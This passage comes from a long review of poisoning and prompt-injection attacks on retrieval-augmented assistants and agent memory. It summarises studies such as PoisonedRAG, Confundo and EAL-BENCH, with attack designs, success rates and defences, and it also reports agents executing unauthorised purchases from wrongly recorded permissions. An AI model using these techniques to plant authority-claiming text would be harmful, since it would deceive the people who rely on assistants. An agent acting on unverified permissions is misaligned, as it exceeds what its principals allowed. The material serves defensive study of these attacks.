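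In 40 attacked sessions without the gate, 18 policies named the attacker and seven attacks succeeded. With the gate, no policy named the attacker, and no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. One attack succeeded when the agent worked from the user's messages alone, but it had also succeeded in the run without compaction. Fei and colleagues then attacked the gate in eight ways, including replaying old messages and withholding a cancellation, and no text from the attacker got through in 608 trials. A simpler filter, which trusted every user message not marked as a summary, accepted replayed messages when they came from a file the agent could edit. These results are encouraging, but they come from replayed benchmark sessions, and the agent in the 40 sessions was gpt-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Nobody has yet reported the gate working in a commercial product.

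It also covers only what the user states. If Amira asks her assistant to do what the pay memo says, the decisive words are in the memo, and the tags on her own messages don't show who wrote the memo. Fei and colleagues prove that the original bound still holds here until something authenticates the memo's source.

### Authority fixed by the channel

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a way to record that source for notes that an agent saves in one session and recalls in another. A monitor outside the model labels each item by the channel it came through, never by its content. The channels are the user's own input, an authenticated tool, the agent's own writing, and anything else, which counts as untrusted. Items from the user or an authenticated tool can support a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data.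 The agent's own notes can only serve as information, and untrusted items can't support any action.

Text from an untrusted source has to keep its label even when its origin is obscured. Suppose Ben's wiki note goes into the assistant's memory. The assistant may paraphrase it as if it were its own conclusion, or a trusted tool may receive the words as input and return them. Ben might also put the claim on three pages to make it look well supported. Under Louck's rules, a paraphrase or tool output inherits the least trusted label among its inputs, and repeating an untrusted item adds no support. An untrusted value can support an action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user gives a fresh, single-use authorisation for that exact action.

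Louck checked the scheme with TLC, a program that explores every reachable state of a formal model. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. Systems that judged an item by its content, or by a record of derivation that paraphrasing could break, reached a state in which untrusted text authorised an action. So did a version of the scheme with the channel labels switched off. The full scheme reached 3,270 states, and untrusted text authorised an action in none of them. TLC also confirmed that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, but Louck's extension of this result to any number of slots and sessions still relies partly on an argument by hand.

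The positive result is less surprising than it may sound, because the model's rule for permitting an action is the same condition that defines safety, as Louck's proof shows. The proof adds a check that paraphrasing, confirmation and storage can't combine to bypass that rule.

In tests on eight models, including gpt-5-chat and claude-opus-4.1, direct attacks on undefended agents succeeded 84% of the time and laundered ones 68%. A defence that scored content for trustworthiness stopped every direct attack but none of the laundered attacks that had succeeded against undefended agents. Louck's scheme stopped both kinds and still permitted every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. He also tested a model that judged whether content was malicious, at several levels of strictness. At the settings that permitted every legitimate action, it allowed at least 25.9% of laundered attacks,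 and it stopped them all only by blocking every action. One would expect this trade-off from Fei and colleagues' theorem when harmful and harmless text look alike.

Louck's guarantee covers actions but not the content of an assistant's written answers. To stop Ben from reading the pay bands in a chat window, the firm would have to treat releasing a restricted document as an action. Even then, a planted page could bias what the assistant tells Amira.

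### Why people can follow memos

The natural objection is that people obey written policies every day. Clara, who works in HR, receives a memo opening the pay bands to all staff, and she starts sending the pay table to anyone who asks, without demanding cryptographic proof. If text can't establish authority, it is hard to see how offices function, and a model that reads as well as Clara should be able to do her job.

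But Clara has more than the text. She knows that the memo came from Amira's account, or from a folder that only HR managers can edit. She may also recognise the signature, or have been at the meeting where Amira announced the change. If she had found the same page on the photocopier, she would probably have rung Amira before sending anything. These facts about where the memo came from are called its provenance, and a model that receives only the body text has none of them.

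Some marks of authority are harder to forge than others. Anyone with a copy of a document can reproduce its letterhead. Letterheads worked fairly well when printing was expensive, and they still work where a forger risks being fired. A handwritten signature is harder to copy, and a digital signature is harder still, because signing a new text requires a secret key. A digital signature accompanies the text and makes genuine memos distinguishable from forged ones, so it is consistent with the theorem. But a program has to verify it, since a model can't reliably do the arithmetic from the text alone, and the signature on an old memo stays valid after the policy has changed.

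People sometimes rely on wording alone, and this works well enough against clumsy fraud. A model, like Clara, should be suspicious of a memo with the wrong job titles. Surrounding evidence can also help. The identical-forgery case assumes that the rest of the prompt is the same whoever wrote the memo, but a genuine change of policy often leaves traces elsewhere, such as minutes or a revised handbook. A model's judgement is therefore useful for raising an alarm, but it is weaker grounds for releasing a file, because a writer who can plant one page can often plant the supporting pages too.

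In a more promising version of the objection, the prompt would include the author and folder of every passage, so the model would have the same information as Clara. The bound would no longer apply in the same form, because the process would no longer be text-only. But the model might not always use the information correctly, since Ye and colleagues found that models often infer the speaker from style. Ben could also type a line that looks like an author field into his own page. Ordinary code can avoid both problems by reading the author from a separate record and applying the rule before any text reaches the model.

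### When the record of origin is wrong

All these results shift trust to the record of where text came from. Anderson stated in 1972 that the reference monitor depends on the system having correctly identified every user. If Ben learns Amira's password and posts his memo from her account, the record will list her as the author, and a gate that relies on it will treat the memo as hers. Fei and colleagues' gate also depends on the record, since it treats any text a user pastes into a message as the user's own. If Amira copies a paragraph from Ben's wiki page into her request, the paragraph will carry a valid tag.

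Ordinary administration can make the record of who wrote a text unreliable, even without an attack. When a firm moves its files to a new drive, the migration program may be listed as the author of every file. A trusted payroll tool may return a comment field that any employee can edit. Fei and colleagues address the payroll case by assigning trust to each field separately, so that the salary figure can be tagged as trusted without extending that trust to the comment. This still requires someone to know which fields contain text written by other people.

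Requiring two sources limits the damage from one bad label. Louck tested this on three models by corrupting sources that the monitor trusted. With a threshold of two, no attacks succeeded when one source was corrupted, but 67% succeeded when two independent sources were corrupted. The rate was also 67% when the two corrupted sources drew on the same underlying system and the monitor counted them separately. It fell to zero when the monitor counted them as one because they shared a system. Raising the threshold to three stopped the attacks from two independent sources, but it also led to more requests for the user to confirm legitimate actions.

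An accurate record of who wrote a document can still fail to show whether the document has authority. Clara may have written a memo that only Amira was entitled to issue, or the record may correctly name Amira as the author of the 2022 policy, which the firm has since withdrawn. To decide either case, the system needs a current record of who may change the rule on pay bands and which version is in force. An administrator has to maintain that record outside the documents it governs.

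## Laboratory experiments on poisoned document collections

Corpus poisoning experiments provide the largest body of evidence on whether a page that falsely claims authority would change an assistant's answers. In these experiments, researchers add false texts to a document collection and count the wrong answers that follow. Few of the experiments involve permissions, but a planted permission, like a planted fact, can affect an answer only if the search returns it and the model follows it.

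### Being found and being believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual form of the attack. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, for instance that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and tries to make the system give that answer to anyone who asks. The attacker can't read the knowledge base or query the language model, and can only add a few texts by editing Wikipedia, publishing a web page or, inside a company, saving a file.

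Let *q* be the question, *a*\* the wrong answer, *D* the knowledge base and Γ the set of planted texts. Each planted text *p* should meet a retrieval condition and a generation condition:

$$p \in \mathrm{Top}_k(q;\, D \cup \Gamma) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G(q, p) = a^{*}$$

The retrieval condition holds if *p* is among the *k* texts most similar to the question once the attacker has added Γ to the knowledge base. The generation condition holds if the model *G* gives the wrong answer when *p* is the only text in its context. A real prompt usually contains genuine passages too, so meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that produces the wrong answer on its own is also more likely to do so alongside other passages.

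The two conditions can conflict. A text that resembles the question is easy to find but may not contain an answer, and a convincing false article may not resemble the question enough to rank highly. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. They ran the attack with and without access to the embedding model's parameters. The figures below are for attacks without access unless stated otherwise.

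The tests used three public collections: Natural Questions, with 2.7 million texts, HotpotQA, with 5.2 million, and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million. For each collection, Zou and colleagues selected 100 questions with short factual answers, used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five texts at a time. Using Google's PaLM 2, it gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. The lowest rate for any of the eight models tested was 88%. Most of those models were out of date by the time Zou and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

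The attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions when the researchers repeated the test on a bigger collection, 21 million passages of Wikipedia. Only the top five texts reach the model, and a planted text has to outrank the few genuine passages on its subject to be among them, so adding passages on other subjects gives little protection.

The number of planted texts mattered much more. Because the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, the model often saw nothing else. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted texts in the prompt directly:

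| Planted texts among the five in the prompt | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text among four genuine ones still produced the wrong answer about half the time. A genuine passage may be on the right subject without containing the answer, so the four genuine texts did not necessarily all contradict the planted one.

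Removing either part of the planted text showed why the attack used both. Texts with only the part meant for retrieval reached the prompt every time, but the system gave the wrong answer to just 2% to 6% of questions. Texts with only the false content made up 48% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions, and the success rate fell from 97% to 69%. On HotpotQA, the false content alone succeeded every time because it resembled the questions closely enough to be retrieved. The wiki note at Ben's firm might do the same for a question about pay bands, even if its writer knew nothing about embedding models.

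The planted texts hardly affected questions that the attack did not target. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions, and the search returned a planted text for 0.3% of them. None of the answers changed. A firm that tested its assistant with a fixed list of questions would be unlikely to notice the attack.

### Instructions, refusals and fewer texts

In *HijackRAG*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) planted instructions instead of false facts. They argued that ordinary prompt injection fails against RAG because the search never returns the injected text, so they added material to make it retrievable. Their attacker has the same limits as Zou and colleagues' attacker. In the weaker version, the attacker knows the embedding model's architecture but not its parameters. An attack succeeded if the system printed a fixed phrase unrelated to the question. Zhang and colleagues report consistently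 high success, including when the system used a different embedding model from the one they had prepared the attack for.

False facts may still be a more serious threat than planted instructions. For comparison, Zou and colleagues tested simple planted instructions, which succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, 71% from MS MARCO and 93% from HotpotQA. False facts succeeded more often on all three datasets. Zou and colleagues also expected instructions to be easier to detect. Fei and colleagues' results with newer models also suggest that false facts are the more serious threat.

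Later attacks needed fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than existing attacks. This limit is more realistic for an office, where five new pages answering the same obscure question would look odd.

*UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that groups similar questions and plants one text for each group. With 100 texts planted in collections of up to millions of texts, the attack succeeded on over 90% of questions, in sets of 500 to 2,000 on diverse subjects. At Zou and colleagues' rate of five texts per question, 2,000 questions would have required 10,000 texts. But the attacker needs the parameters of the embedding model, which are public for many systems. Geng and colleagues also consider an attacker who doesn't know which questions people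 will ask and prepares the texts using a different set of questions.

One text can cover many questions only if the attacker wants the same kind of output for all of them, such as a refusal or a link to a malicious website. One of Geng and colleagues' examples is a message that tells users they have reached the access limit for a document and should visit another site. This false message doesn't change anyone's access rights, but a user who believed it would stop looking for a document they were entitled to read.

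*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single "blocker" document can make a system refuse to answer a particular question. Its new method requires the attacker to send the system queries and observe the answers, but not to know how the system works inside. The resulting documents are effective but easy to detect. The paper argues that existing measures of safety and trustworthiness don't capture resistance to this attack. A test that rewards caution could give a high score to a system under this attack, because a refusal can look like caution.

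### Chunks and rephrased questions

Most of these experiments store each planted text whole and then ask exactly the question the attacker expected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, point out that working systems split documents into chunks, which may separate the part of a planted text that resembles the question from the part that contains the false answer. Users also phrase the same question in different ways. Hu and colleagues found that existing attacks lost much of their effect under these conditions, and warned that firms testing themselves with such attacks could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

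Researchers developed an attack called Confundo, in which they trained a small language model to write planted texts. During training, they split each text at a random point and rewarded the model according to whichever half worked better. They also rewarded it for texts that still worked when the question was rephrased. The attacker can't query the target system and doesn't know its chunk size, embedding model or language model.

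The target systems used 128-token chunks and retrieved three at a time, and each question had one planted text of about 31 words. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama3-8b as the target model, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time. The next best attack, AuthChain, succeeded 54% of the time, and PoisonedRAG less often. Rephrasing the questions lowered Confundo's success rate by 7% and those of the older attacks by a further 40% to 50%. When Hu and colleagues trained Confundo without the parts that dealt with chunking and rephrasing, its success rate fell to about 60%, although the search still returned 91% of its texts.

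AuthChain adds signs of official backing to a false statement to make it more credible. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the false statement comes with the name of a government department and a date. Confundo's text for the same question cites nobody and repeats the wrong answer in several forms. The attacks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an official tone, but it does show that a planted text can succeed without one.

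Chunking alone does not explain the difference between PoisonedRAG's original 97% and its result here. The questions and models were different, and Confundo's standard setting allowed one planted text, while Zou and colleagues had used five. In their own tests, one planted text among five succeeded only 44% to 54% of the time, even without chunking.

### The rest of the collection

An attack's success also depends on the other documents in the collection. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested an attack on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. The attack splits its content between two documents, one mostly harmless and one with dangerous advice, and both must be among the top five results for the target question. Both ranked that high in 19 of 50 attempts (38%). To keep the documents hidden otherwise, Thornton also required that they appear for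 fewer than 30% of ordinary questions. Only three attempts (6%) met both requirements.

He then combined the vector search with BM25, an older method that scores a document by the exact words it shares with the question. With both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the combined score is

$$s = \alpha v + (1-\alpha) b$$

where *v* is the vector score, *b* the BM25 score and α the weight given to vectors. At weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, none of the 50 attempts got both documents into the top five. The attacker had tuned the wording to produce similar vectors, and the result shared too few exact words with the question. Adding keywords afterwards didn't help in any of 25 variations.

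The defence looked much weaker when the attacker tuned the documents for both kinds of search from the start. Both documents then reached the top five in all 25 attempts, and 20% to 44% of attempts also met the requirement to stay hidden. Thornton compares these last figures with the original 38% and concludes that combined search makes the attack considerably harder. However, the 38% counts attempts in which both documents were retrieved, whether or not they stayed hidden. The comparable figures are these:

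| Attack and search method | Both documents retrieved | Both retrieved and otherwise hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for vectors, vector search | 38% | 6% |
| Tuned for vectors, combined search | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned for both, combined search | 100% | 20–44% |

On either measure, the better-informed attacker did better against combined search than the original attacker did against vector search alone. The last row also comes from a sample of only 2,000 documents, where the planted pair had less competition. Thornton didn't test the improved attack on vector search either, so the experiment can't show how much combined search protects against an attacker who expects it. Thornton recommends a vector weight of 0.5 or less. All three weights stopped the original attack, but the improved attack did best at 0.3 and worst at 0.7.

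Results were very different when Thornton ran 25 attacks on a general collection, a sample of Wikipedia articles. The search returned both planted documents for the target question every time, but it also returned them for nearly every harmless question, because few other articles used the vocabulary of computer security. A collection about security, by contrast, has many genuine documents similar to a planted one about bypassing logins.

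A small test on 156,777 documents from a maker of network security products suggests that attackers need to know their target. Documents prepared for other collections never reached the top results in three scenarios, while those Thornton prepared with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three. An employee of Ben's firm would have an advantage because they know the firm's vocabulary and can probably guess how colleagues ask about pay.

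### Counting successes

All these studies report something like an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieved its intended result. For *M* target questions, Zou and colleagues' version is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,G\big(q_i,\ \mathrm{Top}_k(q_i;\, D \cup \Gamma)\big) = a_i^{*}\,\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the system gives the attacker's answer to question *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The other studies fill in the bracket differently:

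| Study | Planted texts | What counts as a success | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Five per question | The wrong answer appears somewhere in the output | 91–99% with PaLM 2 |
| Geng and colleagues | 100 for up to 2,000 questions | The output serves a general aim, such as a refusal or a link | Over 90% |
| Hu and colleagues | One per question | The system gives the chosen wrong answer | 88% on one set of questions |
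| Thornton, test of the search | Two per question | The search returns both for the target question and rarely for others | 6% with vector search |
| Thornton, test of the models | Two, placed in the prompt with five harmless documents | The output contains usable parts of the planted advice | 47–93%, depending on the model |

The 6% and the 88% use different definitions of success, so they don't show that one attack is weaker than the other. Thornton's Wikipedia test shows how much the definition matters. He records a success rate of 0% because the planted documents turned up everywhere, even though every person who asked the target question would have had both documents in their prompt. Under Zou and colleagues' definition, the rate would have depended on how the model responded.

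Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared in the output, a simple test that can miscount. When they checked some of the results by hand, the success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. One miscounted output named the wrong composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*, but only "in an alternate universe", a phrase from the planted text, and then named the right one.

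Thornton scored the same model outputs in two ways. Software that looked for the planted advice found it in nine of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 15 answers, while a language model acting as judge found a safety violation in only one. For GPT-4o, the software found the advice in eight answers and the judge found 13 violations. The two scores can differ because an answer can repeat a dangerous passage to warn against it, and a harmful answer can use different words. The samples are also small. GPT-5.3 had the lowest attack rate, 47%, but that was only one answer fewer than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.3 ran with a setting that made its output more random.

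Comparisons within one study are more reliable, as long as only one thing changes. The effect of adding planted texts in Zou and colleagues' experiment is good evidence, and so is the effect of training Confundo for chunking.

### Defences that inspect or combine passages

Several defences check each text for unusual features. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, as with a string of random words. Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold strict enough to catch most planted texts also rejected many genuine ones. GPT-4 had written the false content, so it read normally. Confundo's texts were more predictable than the collection they were planted in, with an average perplexity of 13 against 23. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG because no two planted texts were the same.

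Rewording the user's question before the search reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only slightly, from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Rewording both the question and the retrieved passages reduced Confundo's success rate from 88% to 73% with Llama3-8b as the target model. Retrieving more text had a larger effect, since an attacker who has planted five texts can fill only a tenth of a prompt that holds 50. But even then the attack succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, and the longer prompts take more computation to process.

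RobustRAG uses the genuine passages more systematically, by having the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combining the answers. A planted passage therefore can't influence how the model uses the others, which provably limits the damage if few enough passages are planted. The defense needs genuine passages to outnumber planted ones, but in PoisonedRAG's main test 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so a vote among them would return the attacker's answer.

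Voting works better when only one of five passages is planted, but the result depends largely on what the other four contain. An encyclopedia may state a famous person's job on many pages, while a firm's policy on pay bands might appear in just one file. The other three passages in Ben's prompt could be about holidays or expenses, which would leave the vote at one against one. Three old versions of a policy would also outvote the current one.

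TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by similarity to find sets that look planted, then has the model assess the remaining passages using its own knowledge. Grouping is well suited to detecting an attack that plants five similar texts for one question. But a single planted text doesn't form a group, and genuine versions of the same policy may be as similar to one another as forgeries are. The model's own knowledge can help it detect a false statement about who runs OpenAI, but not one about who may see the pay bands at a firm of forty people.

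Once somebody has reported a wrong answer, RAGForensics traces the answer to the texts in the knowledge base that caused it, so that an administrator can delete them. The genuine passages don't have to outnumber the planted ones, but somebody has to notice the problem. Ben would be unlikely to report an answer that correctly told him his colleagues' pay, and deleting the note afterwards wouldn't undo the disclosure.

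A document's retrieval history can also reveal that it was planted. Thornton calculated the share of each document's retrievals that came from sensitive questions. A document retrieved only for sensitive questions is suspicious. With the threshold set at one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, this test caught two-thirds of planted documents in the Wikipedia collection but only a sixth in the security collection. It would probably also flag a genuine policy on pay, since people retrieve that policy only by asking about pay.

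A defence needs testing against attackers who know about it. Geng and colleagues tried reworded questions, longer prompts and several RAG systems designed for robustness, and found all of them insufficient against UniC-RAG, an attack they had not built to defeat any particular defence. Thornton's work on combined search comes closer to a proper test, and shows that a weak adaptive attack can make a defence look safer than it is. When he added keywords to documents already tuned for vectors, the defence held in every variation, but the next attack he tried got both documents through every time.

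### Wrong answers and restricted files

None of these success rates measures the release of a restricted document. The attacker already knows the answer they want because they wrote it into the planted text. Usually, the planted document displaces other sources, and the requester gets a wrong answer or none.

Unlike a planted fact, the false permission in design A's wiki note has to make the model break the firm's own instruction. Poisoning experiments give good reason to expect the search to find a note on the right subject. They provide much less evidence about whether the model would then follow it, since a false fact about OpenAI at most contradicts other passages and the model's own knowledge, while the note contradicts a rule set by the operator. A 97% success rate for planted facts therefore can't be used to estimate how often a planted permission would work.

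The gate in design B would do nothing against PoisonedRAG, because the attacker wants as many people as possible to read the planted text. Defending against poisoning depends more on who may write to the collection. In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker is assumed to be able to add text, which is reasonable for systems that collect text from the web. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this by using Confundo to protect a website from copying. They hid planted text in the code of a made-up academic's home page, where human visitors couldn't see it. A system that had copied the page could then answer only 2 of 40 questions about the academic that it had answered correctly from an unprotected version.

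The assumption that an attacker can add a document is harder to meet for a private knowledge base, because an outsider first needs a way in. An insider often already has edit access, as with the wiki at Ben's firm. The firm could leave the wiki open and still have the system answer questions about pay using only pages that HR alone can edit. The note would then never reach the model for those questions, however well it was written.

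## Laboratory experiments on text that states a rule or a permission

The wiki note at Ben's firm is a claim about what people may do, whereas most poisoning experiments use false claims about the world, such as who runs a company. Several studies from 2026 use text closer to the note: operating rules, policies with a limited scope, and permissions. The studies differ in where they place the text and what they count as a failure, and both differences affect how far the results apply to a company assistant.

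### A planted rule among sixty

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, attacked a simulated military control system they had built. An operator types a command, such as an order to secure all the gates of a site. The system retrieves the three most relevant of 60 policy rules, and a language model, Llama 3.2, uses them to assign drones, ground vehicles and a robot to positions. The attacker can add rules and knows the embedding model, but can't change existing rules or see the operator's commands.

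This attacker needed a rule that would match almost any command, unlike the attacker in PoisonedRAG, who chose a question in advance. A single planted rule reached the model's context for 17 of 20 test commands (85%). When the command was to secure all the gates, the planted rule ranked first and directed every unit to the north gate. The genuine rule, which required at least one unit at each gate, ranked second. With five planted rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were planted, and planting as many as 20 made little further difference.

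Solanki and colleagues describe this as corrupting the system's decisions, but they counted a mission as a failure whenever a planted rule reached the model's context, regardless of what orders the model then gave. They do not report how many orders changed. Llama 3.2 may have ignored the planted rule in some of the 17 cases, particularly when the context also contained a genuine rule that contradicted it. The collection also held only 60 rules, so a planted rule had few others to outrank. A firm's knowledge base is far larger, although it may hold only a few passages about pay.

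Their defence, CLD-KB, checks every retrieved rule in two ways before the model sees it. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around known examples, flags rules whose vectors fall outside the boundary of the 60 genuine ones. The other check relies on the fact that each genuine rule belongs to one of three categories: workflow, rules of engagement or capability. Let *d_c*(*r*) be the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between rule *r* and the nearest genuine rule in category *c*. The check then computes

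$$\mathrm{spread}(r) = \max_c d_c(r) - \min_c d_c(r)$$

A genuine rule should be close to its own category and further from the others, which gives it a large spread. The planted rules mixed the vocabulary of all three categories, so their spread was small. CLD-KB deletes any rule that has a spread below 0.17 or falls outside the boundary, and replaces it with the next-best candidate.

In the tests, CLD-KB caught all 24 planted rules, deleted none of the 60 genuine ones, and added about 7 milliseconds per command. Of five standard detectors, two caught no planted rules and two caught 13. The support vector machine on its own caught all 24 but also flagged one genuine rule.

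These results are probably too favourable. Solanki and colleagues set the 0.17 threshold after seeing the spreads of both genuine and planted rules, and they counted false alarms on the same 60 rules that the detectors had learned from. Their formula, as written, also makes each of those rules its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0, which increases its spread. A genuine rule added later wouldn't have this advantage, so CLD-KB might delete it. They also didn't test an attacker who keeps to the vocabulary of one category.

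After Llama 3.2 proposes its orders, a second language model compares the retrieved rules with a verified copy of the rule base and flags any rule that isn't in that copy. Retrieving rules only from the verified copy would be a simpler defence, and would remove the need to guess which ones look planted.

### A true rule applied to the wrong question

A rule can be genuine and still mislead, like the engineering department's page that opens project files to everyone on "the team". Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, call this rule-scope misapplication. They define a rule *r* as applicable to a task *T* only if the rule's documented scope, σ(*r*), covers what the task asks about:

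$$\mathrm{Applicable}(r, T) \iff \sigma(r)\ \text{covers}\ \mathrm{scope}(T)$$

One of their examples concerns Android. Most of Android is under the Apache 2.0 licence, but patches to its kernel, the core of the operating system, are under GPLv2. Two added documents explained the kernel rule accurately and stated that it covered only kernel patches. After reading them, a model named GPLv2 as the licence for most Android software.

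Fan and colleagues built a system called LENS to produce such cases. Language-model agents look for a true rule that could lead to a chosen wrong answer and write two or three documents around it. They then test the documents on a stand-in model and revise them, without feedback from the models under attack. The attacker can add documents but can't change the question, the search, the existing collection or the operator's prompt.

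The researchers made 1,000 attempts on each of four public sets of questions. They used only questions that all three target models had answered correctly before the attack, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors. The targets were Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each received five retrieved documents and answered 20 times.

On average, the models gave the attacker's answer in 47.1% of the 4,000 attempts, counting as failures the 1,243 in which LENS did not produce acceptable documents. The three models were almost equally vulnerable, at 46.5% to 48.4%. When the search returned every planted document, the average rate was 71.9%. PoisonedRAG reached 67.3% on the same questions with one planted document, so a false statement worked better than a misapplied true one.

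Human annotators checked 240 of the finished LENS document sets and found that 75.8% met all the conditions in the attack's definition, such as supported facts and a clearly stated scope. In a separate set of 240 attempts, counting only the valid attacks gave a rate of 36.1%, which is the better estimate of how often a true rule misleads by itself.

Deleting the misleading documents would do harm too, because their rules apply to some questions. Fan and colleagues paired 240 of the attacks with questions that the rule did cover. With the same documents in the prompt, the models answered 84.7% of those questions correctly, but gave the attacker's answer to the original questions 70.8% of the time. With neutral text of the same length instead, they gave the attacker's answer 1.9% of the time.

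In 76.2% of the cases where a model had given the attacker's answer, the same model correctly answered that the rule didn't apply when the researchers asked it directly. A firm therefore can't test design A by asking the model whether a wiki page can change the access policy. The model may correctly answer that the page can't, and still follow the page when somebody asks about pay.

Fan and colleagues used this ability in a defence that calls the model twice. In the first call, the model lists the rules in the retrieved text, notes the scope of each and judges whether it applies to the question. In the second, it answers using only the rules it has approved. They compared this applicability audit with other checks that received the same information and had the same limits on computation:

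| Check before the answer | Attacker's answer given | Correct answers where the rule does apply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Fact-checking | 65.1% | 81.6% |
| A general second look | 61.9% | 83.3% |
| Checking that documents fit the task | 31.2% | 79.5% |
| Applicability audit | 16.4% | 82.1% |

Fact-checking hardly helped because the facts were mostly true. The audit also had to constrain the answer, because when the model judged applicability but its answer was unconstrained, it still gave the attacker's answer 52.7% of the time. Replacing the model's own lists and judgements with human-checked labels reduced the rate from 16.4% to 5.4%. The remaining errors arose partly because the audit enforces its verdicts through a prompt, which the model can fail to follow. On another 1,000 attempts, attackers who knew about the audit raised their success rate from 12.1% to 24.1%.

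The audit suits the engineering page because the model could compare "the team" with Ben's job in sales. It wouldn't stop the note about pay bands, which covers all staff and so applies to Ben if its writer had the authority to make the rule. Fan and colleagues leave that condition out of their test because they assume that the user or the application has already fixed which sources may supply rules.

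### Permissions that an agent records wrongly

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) is mainly about authority, although its experiments involve no attacker. Its test, EAL-BENCH, uses two language models, a writer and an executor. The writer reads an organisation's messages and keeps a memory of who may do what. The executor receives a request and the memory, but not the original messages, and decides whether to act. A hidden program works out the correct permissions from the valid grants, changes and withdrawals.

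In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 with a caterer on lunches and coffee, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". Nobody with authority has approved refreshments, but the writer adds them to the permission. When somebody asks the executor for $6,000 of refreshments, it places the order.

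Cerruti and colleagues measured the two steps of this failure separately. Let *F* be the event that the memory shows an unauthorised request as permitted, and *G* the event that the executor carries the request out. Among unauthorised requests,

$$P(F \text{ and } G) = P(F)\,P(G \mid F)$$

When seven writers updated structured records from each new batch of messages, the memory contained false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Executors acted on false permissions in 99.0% of trials. In the purchasing tasks, the memory contained false permissions for 25.9% of unauthorised requests, so at that rate executors would carry out about 25.6%. They actually carried out 26.6%, because they occasionally acted without a false permission.

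To confirm the cause, the researchers replaced each faulty memory with a correct one and repeated the request. Only 1 of 390 trials then ended in an unauthorised action. Changing the executor from GPT-OSS-120B to DeepSeek V4 Pro made almost no difference.

The method of keeping the memory mattered much more. The table gives the share of unauthorised requests that the executors carried out:

| How the writer kept the memory | Purchasing | Cybersecurity | Finance |
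|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from all messages | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Free text, updated after each batch | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Structured records, written once from all messages | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Structured records, updated after each batch | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from all messages every three batches | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% |

A writer that sees every message can usually work out which permission is current, but one that sees only its old notes and the latest batch of messages carries its mistakes forward. Rebuilding the notes corrected these mistakes only temporarily. In a smaller test on purchasing, the executors carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

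The memory permitted more unauthorised requests when people repeated an outdated permission. In one set of purchasing histories, it permitted 0.5% of these requests with no repetition, 17.5% after two repetitions and 13.4% after four. The firm's withdrawn 2022 policy on pay bands could spread in the same way through emails and meeting notes. Writers also treated the executor's log of its own actions as a source of permissions. They created 171 permission records that cited only that log, compared with 4 in a control that received neutral messages.

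One defence, a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it, cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%. But it also reduced the share of legitimate requests that the executors carried out from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. Another defence, an instruction to record only permissions from an authorised approver, worked well in purchasing and finance. In cybersecurity, however, it raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the writers produced more malformed updates and old permissions stayed in force.

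The 99.0% comes from executors that Cerruti and colleagues chose because they made no mistakes with a correct memory. These executors couldn't see the original messages and had no instruction that contradicted the memory, so it was reasonable for them to follow it. The figure therefore doesn't show that models obey nearly every false permission. In design A, the firm's own rule is in the prompt beside the note, so the model has at least some reason to doubt the note.

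### A forged permission in the user's message

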